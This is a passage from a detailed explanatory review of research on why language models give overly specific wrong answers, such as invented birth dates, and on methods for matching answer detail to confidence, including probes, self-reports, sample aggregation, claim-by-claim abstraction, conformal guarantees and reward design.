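These features are only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers had to push them far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and got weaker effects in the larger Gemma model. The Anthropic account covers only a handful of prompts to a 2024 model, so it can't show how often this failure causes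 errors.

A familiar name also doesn't explain excess detail by itself. "1958" and "March 22, 1958" are both answers, so the model has to override the same default refusal to give either one. A familiar name could explain why ChatGPT answered the question about Bils, but not why it gave a full date.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a component that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In an older Gemma chat model, it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They had excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so in these cases the model answered despite a sign of doubt.

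### Recall and truth

If familiarity drives these signals, they should fail when a model makes a mistake about something it knows well. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with 12,293 unfinished statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the model writes its answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

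If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace is an example, because training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. Otherwise they called it "unassociated", as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

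They then tried to separate correct answers from each kind of error. Some methods used probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The table gives the AUROC for Llama:

| Signal | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
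| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Refusal training gave a similar result. After Llama learned to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, which don't draw on recalled knowledge, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, which do draw on recalled knowledge, about the same share as for questions it could answer correctly (29.5%).

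The last row of the table also weakens the evidence for self-knowledge in the right-hand column. Page views contain no information about the model, yet they did nearly as well as the probes, so a probe could get most of the way to 0.93 by detecting fame.

Part of the contrast between the two columns follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so unsurprisingly the two look alike inside the model. The researchers partly answer this objection by disturbing other parts of the network, which affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, so a weak trace of something besides recall may remain.

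Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors. Weighting the two columns by their shares of errors would give the probability of an answer an AUROC of about 0.80 over all errors. But the share of associated errors was higher for famous names, at about 29% in the most popular group, and people presumably ask about them more often.

### What models report about themselves

Researchers in two 2026 studies reached more optimistic conclusions because they asked models directly, which Cheang and colleagues did not do. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The separation prevented the model from simply endorsing what it had just written.

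They measured how well the reports matched the results with a formula from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reports contain no information, 1 means they are moderately informative, and 2.5 means they are nearly perfect. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published figures.

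| Model | Questions answered correctly | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

All three models were more likely to report knowing the answer to questions they got right, but they also reported knowing the answer to most of the questions they got wrong. If GPT 5.2 had declined to answer whenever it reported not knowing, it would have avoided only 23% of its errors. Claude would have avoided 47% of its errors but also lost 16% of its right answers.

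Park and colleagues trained five small open models with a reward for correct answers and accurate self-reports, which raised their d′ from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy on the questions fell by a point. Learning more answers can't explain that improvement, so the model probably already had information about its own knowledge that it wasn't using in its reports.

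Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation. They first taught this model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which shows that the skill extends to newly learned facts. But the model had just seen the questions it knew, so it could have recognised them rather than checked whether it could recall the answers.

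In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their confidence before and after solving reasoning problems. The models were more accurate when their confidence was higher, but they didn't consistently reason for longer when it was low. Moon found a similar gap in small models, which mostly ignored stated probabilities when deciding whether to answer.

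The ratings varied widely in quality. Cao and colleagues required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a calibration error of at most 0.15, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every check. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings before answering had an AUROC of 0.82 but a calibration error of 0.47, so they ranked the problems well but were far from the true percentages. Gemma 4's ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

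A program that used Sonnet's ratings to decide when to retry a problem raised accuracy on 1,859 problems from 48.3% to 56.9%. It's unclear how much of this gain came from the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 problems, accuracy was 44.0% with one attempt, 47.0% with the full program, and 45.7% with random retries that used the same average number of attempts as the program. With so few problems, the difference between the program and random retries could easily be chance.

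### Learning more facts or knowing the limits

The studies' results are more alike than their titles suggest. Sonnet's confidence ratings after answering had an AUROC of 0.75, and the small Qwen models reached about the same value after training. Yona and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies mostly reported values between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Models evidently have some usable information about which answers are wrong, and the dispute is largely about whether it is enough.

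Yona and colleagues argue that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to avoid most errors without also withholding many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

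They also argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more, not by getting better at recognising what they haven't learned. In the results they reviewed, most leading models rarely declined to answer, and those that made fewer errors also declined many questions they could have answered correctly.

One of Artificial Analysis's results fits this claim poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and almost as many right ones, which it couldn't have done by declining questions at random. It may also have learned more facts and then declined some questions it could have answered, and the scores wouldn't show this. Still, it must be able to tell fairly well what it knows from what it doesn't.

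*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) gives an informal argument that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible. If a system uses part of its capacity to store knowledge, a complete description of its limits has to fit in the rest, but that description must also cover the part that stores it. A model can still express doubt without a complete description. The spread of its probabilities over possible answers is already a rough signal of uncertainty and takes no extra storage.

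Yona and colleagues rely on a similar point when they propose that models report whether they are likely to give the same answer again. That likelihood depends only on the model's internal state, not on whether the answer is true. Such reports would flag the changing birthdays for Bils but not a consistent error, such as the wrong birth year Gemma gives for Harold Urey.

### Separate signals for the year and the day

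Yona and colleagues suggest that a model writing a long answer could flag a specific date as uncertain. Choosing "1958" over "March 22, 1958" is harder, because the model needs separate signals of how certain it is about the year and about the day.

None of the studies of internal activity described here looked for both. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the names in between, which are most like Bils. Cheang and colleagues classified whole answers, and Park and colleagues asked for a single yes or no about each question.

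Cao and colleagues found that when Sonnet attempted the same problem several times, its confidence hardly changed between attempts, with a typical standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.27 between problems. Its ratings helped to identify hard problems but not correct attempts. This is discouraging because a model choosing a level of detail has to compare answers to the same question. But those attempts were rival solutions, whereas a year is part of a full date, so a model might find the year and the date easier to tell apart.

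The results from Cheang and colleagues offer some indirect hope. If a model has learned Bils's year but not the day, it recalls the year and fills in the day without any real link to the name, much as Llama filled in "Portland". The probes detected errors of that kind most easily. But if they did so mainly by recognising obscure names, they would not help here, because the year and the day belong to the same name.

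Word order adds another difficulty. In "March 22, 1958", the month and day come before the year, so a model that can recall only the year must register that the rest is missing before it starts the date if it is to write the year alone. Researchers could test for this by training separate probes on the model's activations just before the date begins, to predict whether the year, month and day will be right. The test would be most useful among people whose year the model gets right, since a probe that detects only fame or general difficulty should do worse there.

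The closest existing evidence comes from probabilities rather than internal activity. While preparing training data, Ellinger and Groh took questions from GRANOLA-EQ and, at each level of detail, compared the probability of the correct answer with those of 20 false alternatives of the same kind. The model passed a level only if the correct answer was more probable than all 20, so it could pass at "a Scottish novelist" and fail at the name "Alistair MacLean". This measures each level separately, as agreement among sampled answers does for dates. But the test requires the correct answer in advance, and Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a model may recognise an answer it couldn't have produced unaided.

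## Making an answer less specific after it is generated

ChatGPT gave three false birthdays for Mark Bils, all with the right year, and a program can extract that year from the answers. Several groups have built methods that make text less specific in this way, whether it is a single answer or a whole biography. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So when they turn a false answer into a true but less specific one, that information was probably already in the model. This inference is weaker when the less specific answer is easy to guess, or when the method consults documents or uses a stronger model to rewrite the answer.

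### Keeping only what several answers share

Yona and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, DRAG ("decoding with response aggregation"), in 2024, alongside GRANOLA-EQ. DRAG samples several answers to the same question. A language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing useful in common. For Bils, the result should be "1958", whereas a majority vote over the same samples could only pick one of the false dates.

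Accepting coarser answers raised DRAG's measured accuracy by nearly 20 points, but that gain doesn't measure how far DRAG improved on ordinary answers. The published results for the smaller PaLM 2 model allow that comparison, and they show that its ordinary answers were wrong on 50% of the questions. DRAG cut this to about 36%, and so did a prompt that let the model decline. With the prompt, the model declined about 20% of the questions. With DRAG, it declined 7% and gave a correct but coarser answer to 20%, up from 5% with ordinary answers. In total, DRAG gave a true answer, at some level of detail, to about 57% of the questions, compared with 50% before. The same figures imply that the share of correct answers at the finest level fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also made some correct answers less specific.

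Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by how many people view the relevant Wikipedia page. As names became more obscure, DRAG's accuracy at the finest level fell steeply, but its accuracy levelled off when coarser answers were accepted. They conclude that models have learned something about rare people and places, only in less detail. Guessing could produce the same pattern, though, because even an obscure person's name hints at a country.

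Ellinger and Groh tried DRAG on their four 2026 models, merging 20 sampled answers to each question. Each cell in the table gives the score for ordinary answers, then the score for DRAG. The scores use their utility measure, which deducts a point for an error and none for declining to answer.

| Model | Dates right | Average score, dates | Places right | Average score, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
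| LFM | 14% → 9% | −0.74 → −0.36 | 31% → 31% | −0.34 → −0.35 |
| Ministral | 38% → 23% | −0.24 → −0.33 | 44% → 43% | −0.12 → 0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% → 71% | 0.20 → 0.36 | 40% → 54% | −0.19 → 0.18 |
| Gemma | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.20 | 59% → 54% | 0.19 → 0.20 |

The score rose in six of the eight cases, but accuracy rose in only three. Some of the gains came from giving no answer. LFM got 9% of its dates right and averaged −0.36, so it can have got at most 45% wrong and must have left at least 45% unanswered. A small model can also fail to merge answers. Ellinger and Groh found that some of LFM's outputs repeated parts of the prompt instead.

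Cutting each date to a fixed level of detail scored higher than DRAG for every model except Qwen. On places, DRAG did clearly better than the best fixed level for Ministral and Qwen, probably because it can decline to answer, whereas replacing a wrong city with a wrong country still leaves an error.

### What agreement between samples can show

DRAG uses agreement between samples as a sign of confidence, so nobody has to ask the model how sure it is. This signal is appealing because it can be measured separately at each level of detail. If 18 of 20 answers contain 1958 but no two share a day, the year has 90% agreement and each day has 5%.

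How specific the final answer is depends on how much agreement the method requires. Suppose a model gives 1958 in 90% of its answers. Five samples will all contain that year 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but 20 samples will do so only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A rule that requires every sample to agree therefore gives vaguer answers as the number of samples grows, although the model's confidence hasn't changed. If the rule requires only 16 of 20 to agree, as Ellinger and Groh's did when they prepared training data, the year is kept about 96% of the time. DRAG's behaviour is harder to predict than this calculation suggests, because a language model merging the answers may ignore a stray one.

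No threshold helps when the samples agree on a false answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as one where the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. DRAG would return such an answer unchanged, including Gemma's wrong birth year for Harold Urey.

### Editing a text claim by claim

Merging is awkward for long answers, because five biographies of the same person differ in what they mention as well as in what they get wrong. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, proposed editing a single text instead, a method they call selective abstraction. One of their examples is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". With invented confidence scores, the method would work like this:

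1. The model splits the sentence into three claims: Earhart was American, was an aviator, and was born on July 24, 1897.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim, say 99%, 99% and 60%.
3. The threshold is 85%, so only the birth date needs work. The model writes a series of coarser versions and rates them too: "July 1897" (70%), "1897" (90%) and "the 1890s" (97%). The last option is to drop the claim.
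4. A program picks the most specific version above the threshold, which is "1897".
5. The model rebuilds the text: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897."

A threshold of 95% would have given "the 1890s". Earhart was born on July 24, so in this example the method removes a true detail because the model's confidence in it was low. The method is close to the rule that Goldsmith and colleagues proposed for human witnesses.

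The method is therefore only as good as the confidence scores. On biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the stated percentages separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The average log-probability of a claim's tokens scored 0.69, and Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) scored 0.35, which means P(True) tended to be higher for false claims than for true ones.

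The prompt includes an instruction that a more general version should have a higher confidence than the version it came from, so the model could produce scores that rise from the full date to the decade just by following it. The rise is therefore not evidence that the model registers the day and the year separately.

### Measuring what the editing gains and loses

To judge the results, Goren and colleagues needed to measure both errors and lost information. Their measure of error, risk, is the share of claims in the text that an automatic checker could not support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. They estimate the information in a claim from how many things of the same kind it fits:

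information = 1 − log(number that fit) ÷ log(total number)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores zero.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. A smaller area under this curve means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. The researchers compared selective abstraction with deleting uncertain claims on five models, using 183 requests for biographies (FactScore) and 76 questions on a wide range of subjects (LongFact). The table gives the areas, multiplied by 100.

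| Model | FactScore, deleting | FactScore, abstracting | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, abstracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons, by 21% on average for FactScore and 13% for LongFact. The largest relative improvement, 35.61%, was for GPT-5.2 on FactScore. Because GPT-5.2 made few errors to begin with, the area shrank by only about 4, compared with 16 for gpt-oss-120b.

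Much of the benefit may come from simply rewriting uncertain claims, rather than from the graded series of versions. Selective abstraction was only 7% better on FactScore and 8% better on LongFact than when Goren and colleagues had the models rewrite each uncertain claim once, with no restriction on how. It clearly beat simpler alternatives, though. At equal coverage, its risk was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than that of prompting the model to match its detail to its uncertainty from the start, and 16 to 26 points lower than that of DRAG, which merged five whole texts.

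Some of the apparent drop in errors could come from making true details less specific. If Wikipedia gives only the year someone was born, for example, the checker counts a correct full date of birth as unsupported and the year alone as supported.

### How many false claims have a true coarser version

Making a claim coarser helps only if a coarser version is true. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide data on how often long answers contain claims with a true coarser version. Their system keeps each claim, replaces it with a single coarser version, or deletes it, depending on how well the available evidence supports it. They ran it on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in answer to all the LongFact questions. A supported claim earned 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an unsupported claim lost 1 point, and a deleted claim scored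 0.

| Treatment of doubtful claims | Claims left | Supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Deleted | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Made coarser or deleted | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Made coarser or deleted, with perfect information about support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from removing claims, and the option of a coarser version added only 0.011. Part of the reason is in the last row, where even a system with perfect information about which versions had support could replace only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims with a coarser version, and had to delete the rest. Coarsening works much better for dates. Cutting them to the year fixed the answers to most of the questions that three of Ellinger and Groh's four models had failed. An invented award may have no true coarser version. Huang and colleagues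 also offered only one coarser version per claim, which limited how many claims they could replace instead of delete.

They also show how easily such a system becomes too vague. Its results depended on two thresholds, which they chose by testing many settings on separate data. When they used fixed thresholds instead, the system made about 2,100 claims less specific, although most were already supported, and the average score fell to 0.852.

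### Guaranteeing an error rate

Huang and colleagues chose those thresholds to keep unsupported claims to at most 10% of the claims that remained, with some allowance for chance. In GPT-5.4's unedited text, only 7.7% of claims were unsupported, so the limit did little to constrain the choice of thresholds for that model. They describe their procedure as a cautious rule, not a full guarantee.

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, does offer a guarantee. The simplest case is ranges of numbers. Epstein and colleagues describe how to correct a model whose ranges are too narrow by measuring how far the true answers to a set of questions fall outside the model's ranges, then widening all new ranges by the amount that would have captured the desired share of those answers.

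*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) extended this idea to text. Suppose researchers have 99 questions with known answers and will accept errors on 10% of new ones. For each question, they find the lowest confidence threshold at and above which the edited answer is always right. They sort the 99 thresholds and use the 90th smallest for all new questions. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the sorted thresholds, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the one in use.

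The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, because the method can always remove the whole answer, and an empty answer contains no errors. With poor scores, though, the method has to remove more detail to meet the guarantee.

In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto deleted doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. This raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. But an answer such as "March 22, 1958" is a single claim, so deleting it is the same as declining to answer.

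In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) make answers less specific by first sampling 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B. They start with the most common answer and add the answers closest to it until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits every answer in the set. They use questions with known answers to determine how large the share must be. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, this method widened the answer from "Kiev" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

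On new questions, accuracy stayed within the range the method guaranteed. Jiang and colleagues also report that the rewritten answers were more accurate than GPT-4o's on SimpleQA. However, GPT-4o's 38% comes from the test's original grading, which they relaxed to accept less specific answers from Llama. The result also doesn't show only what Llama had learned, because GPT-4o decided which answers were close and may have supplied some of the geography. When they asked Llama itself to make its answers less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something".

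### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new questions and the ones used for calibration could swap places without changing the probabilities. Ordinary use can easily violate this. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists users phrasing questions differently, developers switching models, and people deliberately trying to mislead the system as examples. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the sampling temperature, or storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory, made the guarantees substantially less reliable than tests under unchanged settings suggested.

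The guarantee is also an average over questions. A system that is right about 97.5% of famous people and 60% of obscure ones meets a 90% target if 80% of the questions are about famous people. Someone who asks only about obscure economists will get right answers far less than 90% of the time. "Right" also means consistent with the reference used for calibration, so an answer that repeats an error in that reference counts as right.

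Goren and colleagues' version makes the less plausible assumption that individual claims are exchangeable. Claims from the same biography tend to be wrong together, for instance when the model has confused two people with the same name, so 1,000 claims from 20 biographies provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. In their tests, the error rate still came close to the target on average. It was further from the target, but still roughly in line with it, when they set the threshold on LongFact and applied it to biographies.

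Consistent errors also limit all of these methods. Calibration can show that, say, 8% of a model's unanimous answers are false, but not which ones. To reach a 5% error rate, a method that relies on agreement has to withhold true unanimous answers, or make them less specific, along with the false ones.

### Slower answers and vaguer ones

Sampling 20 answers takes roughly 20 times as much computation as writing one, not counting any merging. Selective abstraction needs many extra steps for each text. In a test on ten biographies, it increased the time per biography from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b and from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b, even with the rewriting done in parallel. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer took about as much time, 88.5 seconds, and reduced the share of unsupported claims from 92% to 80% without intentionally removing any information. Selective abstraction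 could lower the share to 64%, but only by giving up nearly two thirds of the information.

Rebuilding the text can also introduce errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtered answers are often incomplete or unhelpful, and that a language model asked to repair them may invent new claims, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Goren and colleagues found that rebuilding distorted only 0.2% of the selected claims, but they did not count any claims that rebuilding added.

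Editing an answer this way can leave false claims in place or remove too much information, and a biography of the film director George Cukor shows both failures. In gpt-oss-20b's original version, 70% of the claims were unsupported. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the editing changed a wrong birth date in 1899 to "the 1890s", which is true. But the text still gave Cukor's date of death as "August 11 1993", a decade too late, because the model had high confidence in that date. A threshold of 98% removed the date, but it also removed 82% of the information, and the biography ended with the statement that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life. Jiang and colleagues had a similar result with a model they trained to rewrite claims. When they asked for more certainty about a man's birth date of May 8, 1994, the model first gave the year, and then wrote that he was born on a day that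 is not "a typical or common birthdate".

Making an answer less specific helps readers more when there are more errors to remove. Goren and colleagues had a language model compare 100 edited answers with the originals and judge which would be more useful to the person asking. It preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. But for GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models, it preferred the original in 12 of 20 cases and the edited answer in 3. In many of those 12 cases, the two versions were about equally correct, so the editing had removed detail without removing an important error.

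## Training models to match detail to confidence

Merging or editing answers takes extra computation for every question. Training does most of that work in advance, so the finished model can write "1958" at the first attempt. Researchers can also test what causes guessing by training copies of one model on different targets or rewards and seeing which copies learn to guess.

### Fine-tuning a model on what its own answers share

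Ellinger and Groh made their training examples from each model's own answers, using the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 samples shared. If that value was a year, they rewrote the sampled answers to give only the year and trained the model on the results. If too few answers agreed even on a century or a continent, they trained the model to write "I don't know".

The researchers did not check these targets against the true answers. They wanted the model to state what it had already learned, because Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found signs that fine-tuning on new facts can increase hallucination. They did use Wikidata to look up which country a city belongs to, which introduced some outside information. They also added between 69 and 85 questions per model from GRANOLA-EQ.

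The table shows results for people who weren't in the training data, before and after fine-tuning. The shares of wrong answers come from comparing the published scores with and without the one-point penalty for errors. The remaining questions got no answer.

| Model | Dates right | Dates wrong | Average score, dates | Places right | Places wrong | Average score, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
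| LFM | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | −0.34 → 0.10 |
| Ministral | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | −0.12 → 0.05 |
| Qwen | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | −0.19 → 0.12 |
| Gemma | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 0.19 → 0.17 |

All four models got more dates right, partly because they learned to give less specific ones. The average value of Ministral's correct dates fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the value of a date that gives only the year. The models also learned to decline questions. After training, LFM left 30% of the date questions unanswered and Ministral 20%, whereas both had answered nearly all before.

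Ministral mostly learned to decline questions about places. It left 62% of them unanswered and got fewer right than before, and its score rose only because it made so few errors. Without a penalty for errors, fine-tuning would have lowered all four models' scores on places.

A fine-tuned model ought to do better than a program that cuts every date to the year, because it can keep a full date that it knows well. Ministral clearly did, with 0.30 against 0.15 for the best fixed cut. Qwen also scored higher, but by a margin that could be chance, and LFM only tied. Gemma did much worse than the cut, with 0.16 against 0.30. (Its small loss on places could easily be chance.)

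Gemma's trouble probably began with its training targets. On validation questions, Gemma's targets for dates would have scored only 0.26, compared with 0.45 for Ministral and Qwen. Gemma's samples often agreed on a false answer, as with Harold Urey's birth year. Fine-tuning changed its answer from January 29, 1898 to 1898, which is less specific but still five years off. Requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the targets' score to 0.36, but Ellinger and Groh used the same threshold for every model and didn't retrain with other thresholds.

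### Whether the habit carries over to other questions

A model could learn to shorten dates without learning anything general about uncertainty. Ellinger and Groh therefore tested the models on SimpleQA, on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and on kinds of GRANOLA-EQ questions left out of training, such as who wrote a book.

After training, some answers changed in the intended way. LFM's answer to who wrote the *Henriade* changed from Jean Racine to "a French author", which is true, since Voltaire wrote it. Qwen's answer to who the actor Paul Gross was married to changed from Katharine Ross to "a Canadian actress and producer", which fits his actual wife, Martha Burns.

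To see whether such changes followed the model's confidence, the researchers ranked the original answers by the average log-probability of their tokens and compared the least confident quarter with the most confident quarter. In every combination of model and test, the least confident answers were more likely to become coarser. When a language model judged the level of detail, the odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for LFM on SimpleQA to 11.26 for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ. If 10% of the most confident answers became coarser, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean that about 13% of the least confident answers did, and 11.26 would mean about 56%.

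Unconfident answers might have had more to remove simply because they started out longer or more detailed. When Ellinger and Groh adjusted for this, all the ratios stayed above 1, though several on TruthfulQA were then too close to 1 to rule out chance.

Matching detail to confidence didn't always make the answers better. On the new GRANOLA-EQ questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 53%, but more than a third of its correct answers were no more informative than "an author" or "someone". Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. It declined to answer about half of these questions before training and only 3% afterwards.

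The researchers also compared each model's old and new answers, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error. Gemma's old answer ranked higher in 1,103 of these comparisons, and in 916 of them the fine-tuned model had replaced a refusal with a wrong answer. The training was meant to discourage unsupported detail, but it taught Gemma to answer almost everything, apparently because so few of its training examples had "I don't know" as the target. Gemma's samples about famous people usually agreed, so only 105 of its 4,339 examples on dates and places had that target, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM.

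### Training towards more detail

Cohen and colleagues address the opposite problem, that a model may name the country when it could have named the city. Their method, InFact, uses questions with lists of correct answers ranked by specificity. In the first stage, the model answers a question. If the answer is correct but not the most specific, they train the model on an answer one level more specific. If the answer is wrong, they train the model to say "I don't know".

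This stage would never teach a model the useful answer about Bils. A model that wrote "March 22, 1958" would learn to decline, and one that wrote "1958" would learn to add a month, whether or not it had any information about the month. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their training may teach a model to abstain when its answer was partly right.

The second stage uses a reward that depends on the level of the answer, counted from the most specific:

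- a correct answer at level j earns 1/√j
- declining earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −1

Used alone, this reward would favour giving only the year. If the levels are day, month and year, a correct year scores 1/√3, or 0.58. With the invented probabilities used earlier, "1958" averages 0.80 × 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.26, while the full date averages −0.92. So a reward that gives a higher score for correct detail can still discourage guessing if it penalises errors enough.

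After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to match detail to confidence, its accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ rose from 61% to 75% and its informativeness from 0.53 to 0.64. On PopQA, the share of its answers that were right rose from 39% to 66%, mainly because it declined about 45% of the questions. The share of all questions it got right fell slightly, from 39% to 36%.

It is less clear that InFact made correct answers more specific. Dividing informativeness by accuracy gives the average value of a correct answer. That value rose for the two smallest models, from 0.83 to 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B, but fell slightly for the three larger ones, whose gain in informativeness came from getting more answers right. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect the model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

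### Rewarding a refusal more than an error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that ignores the level of detail. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and an error earns −1. The paper compares this with a binary reward that gives −1 for declining as well as for errors.

The training method samples a group of answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains three false birthdays and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores 0 and the average is −0.75, so training makes "I don't know" more likely and the false dates less likely.

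The table gives averages over four tests of factual questions, without any documents to consult. It also includes supervised fine-tuning on correct answers.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23% | 61% | 16% |
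| Supervised fine-tuning | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| Three-way reward | 19% | 13% | 68% |

The binary reward almost eliminated refusals, and both models gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. With the three-way reward, Llama's errors fell by more than half, while its correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. Llama must have learned something about which questions to decline, since it would have lost far more correct answers by declining at random.

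Wei and colleagues also tried teaching refusals by imitation. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, used "I don't know" as the target. Trained this way, Qwen gave 11% wrong answers, close to the 13% it gave with the three-way reward, but only 10% right answers, compared with 19% with the reward.

After training with the three-way reward, Qwen declined 91% of the questions on the hardest of the four tests. It got 4% right, down from 8% before training, and 5% wrong, so it scored slightly below a model that never answers. The reward favors most of these refusals, because declining scores better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. But it gives the model no incentive to answer with just a year when the reference answer is a full date.

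### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model answer and rewards it for stating how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a second term to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

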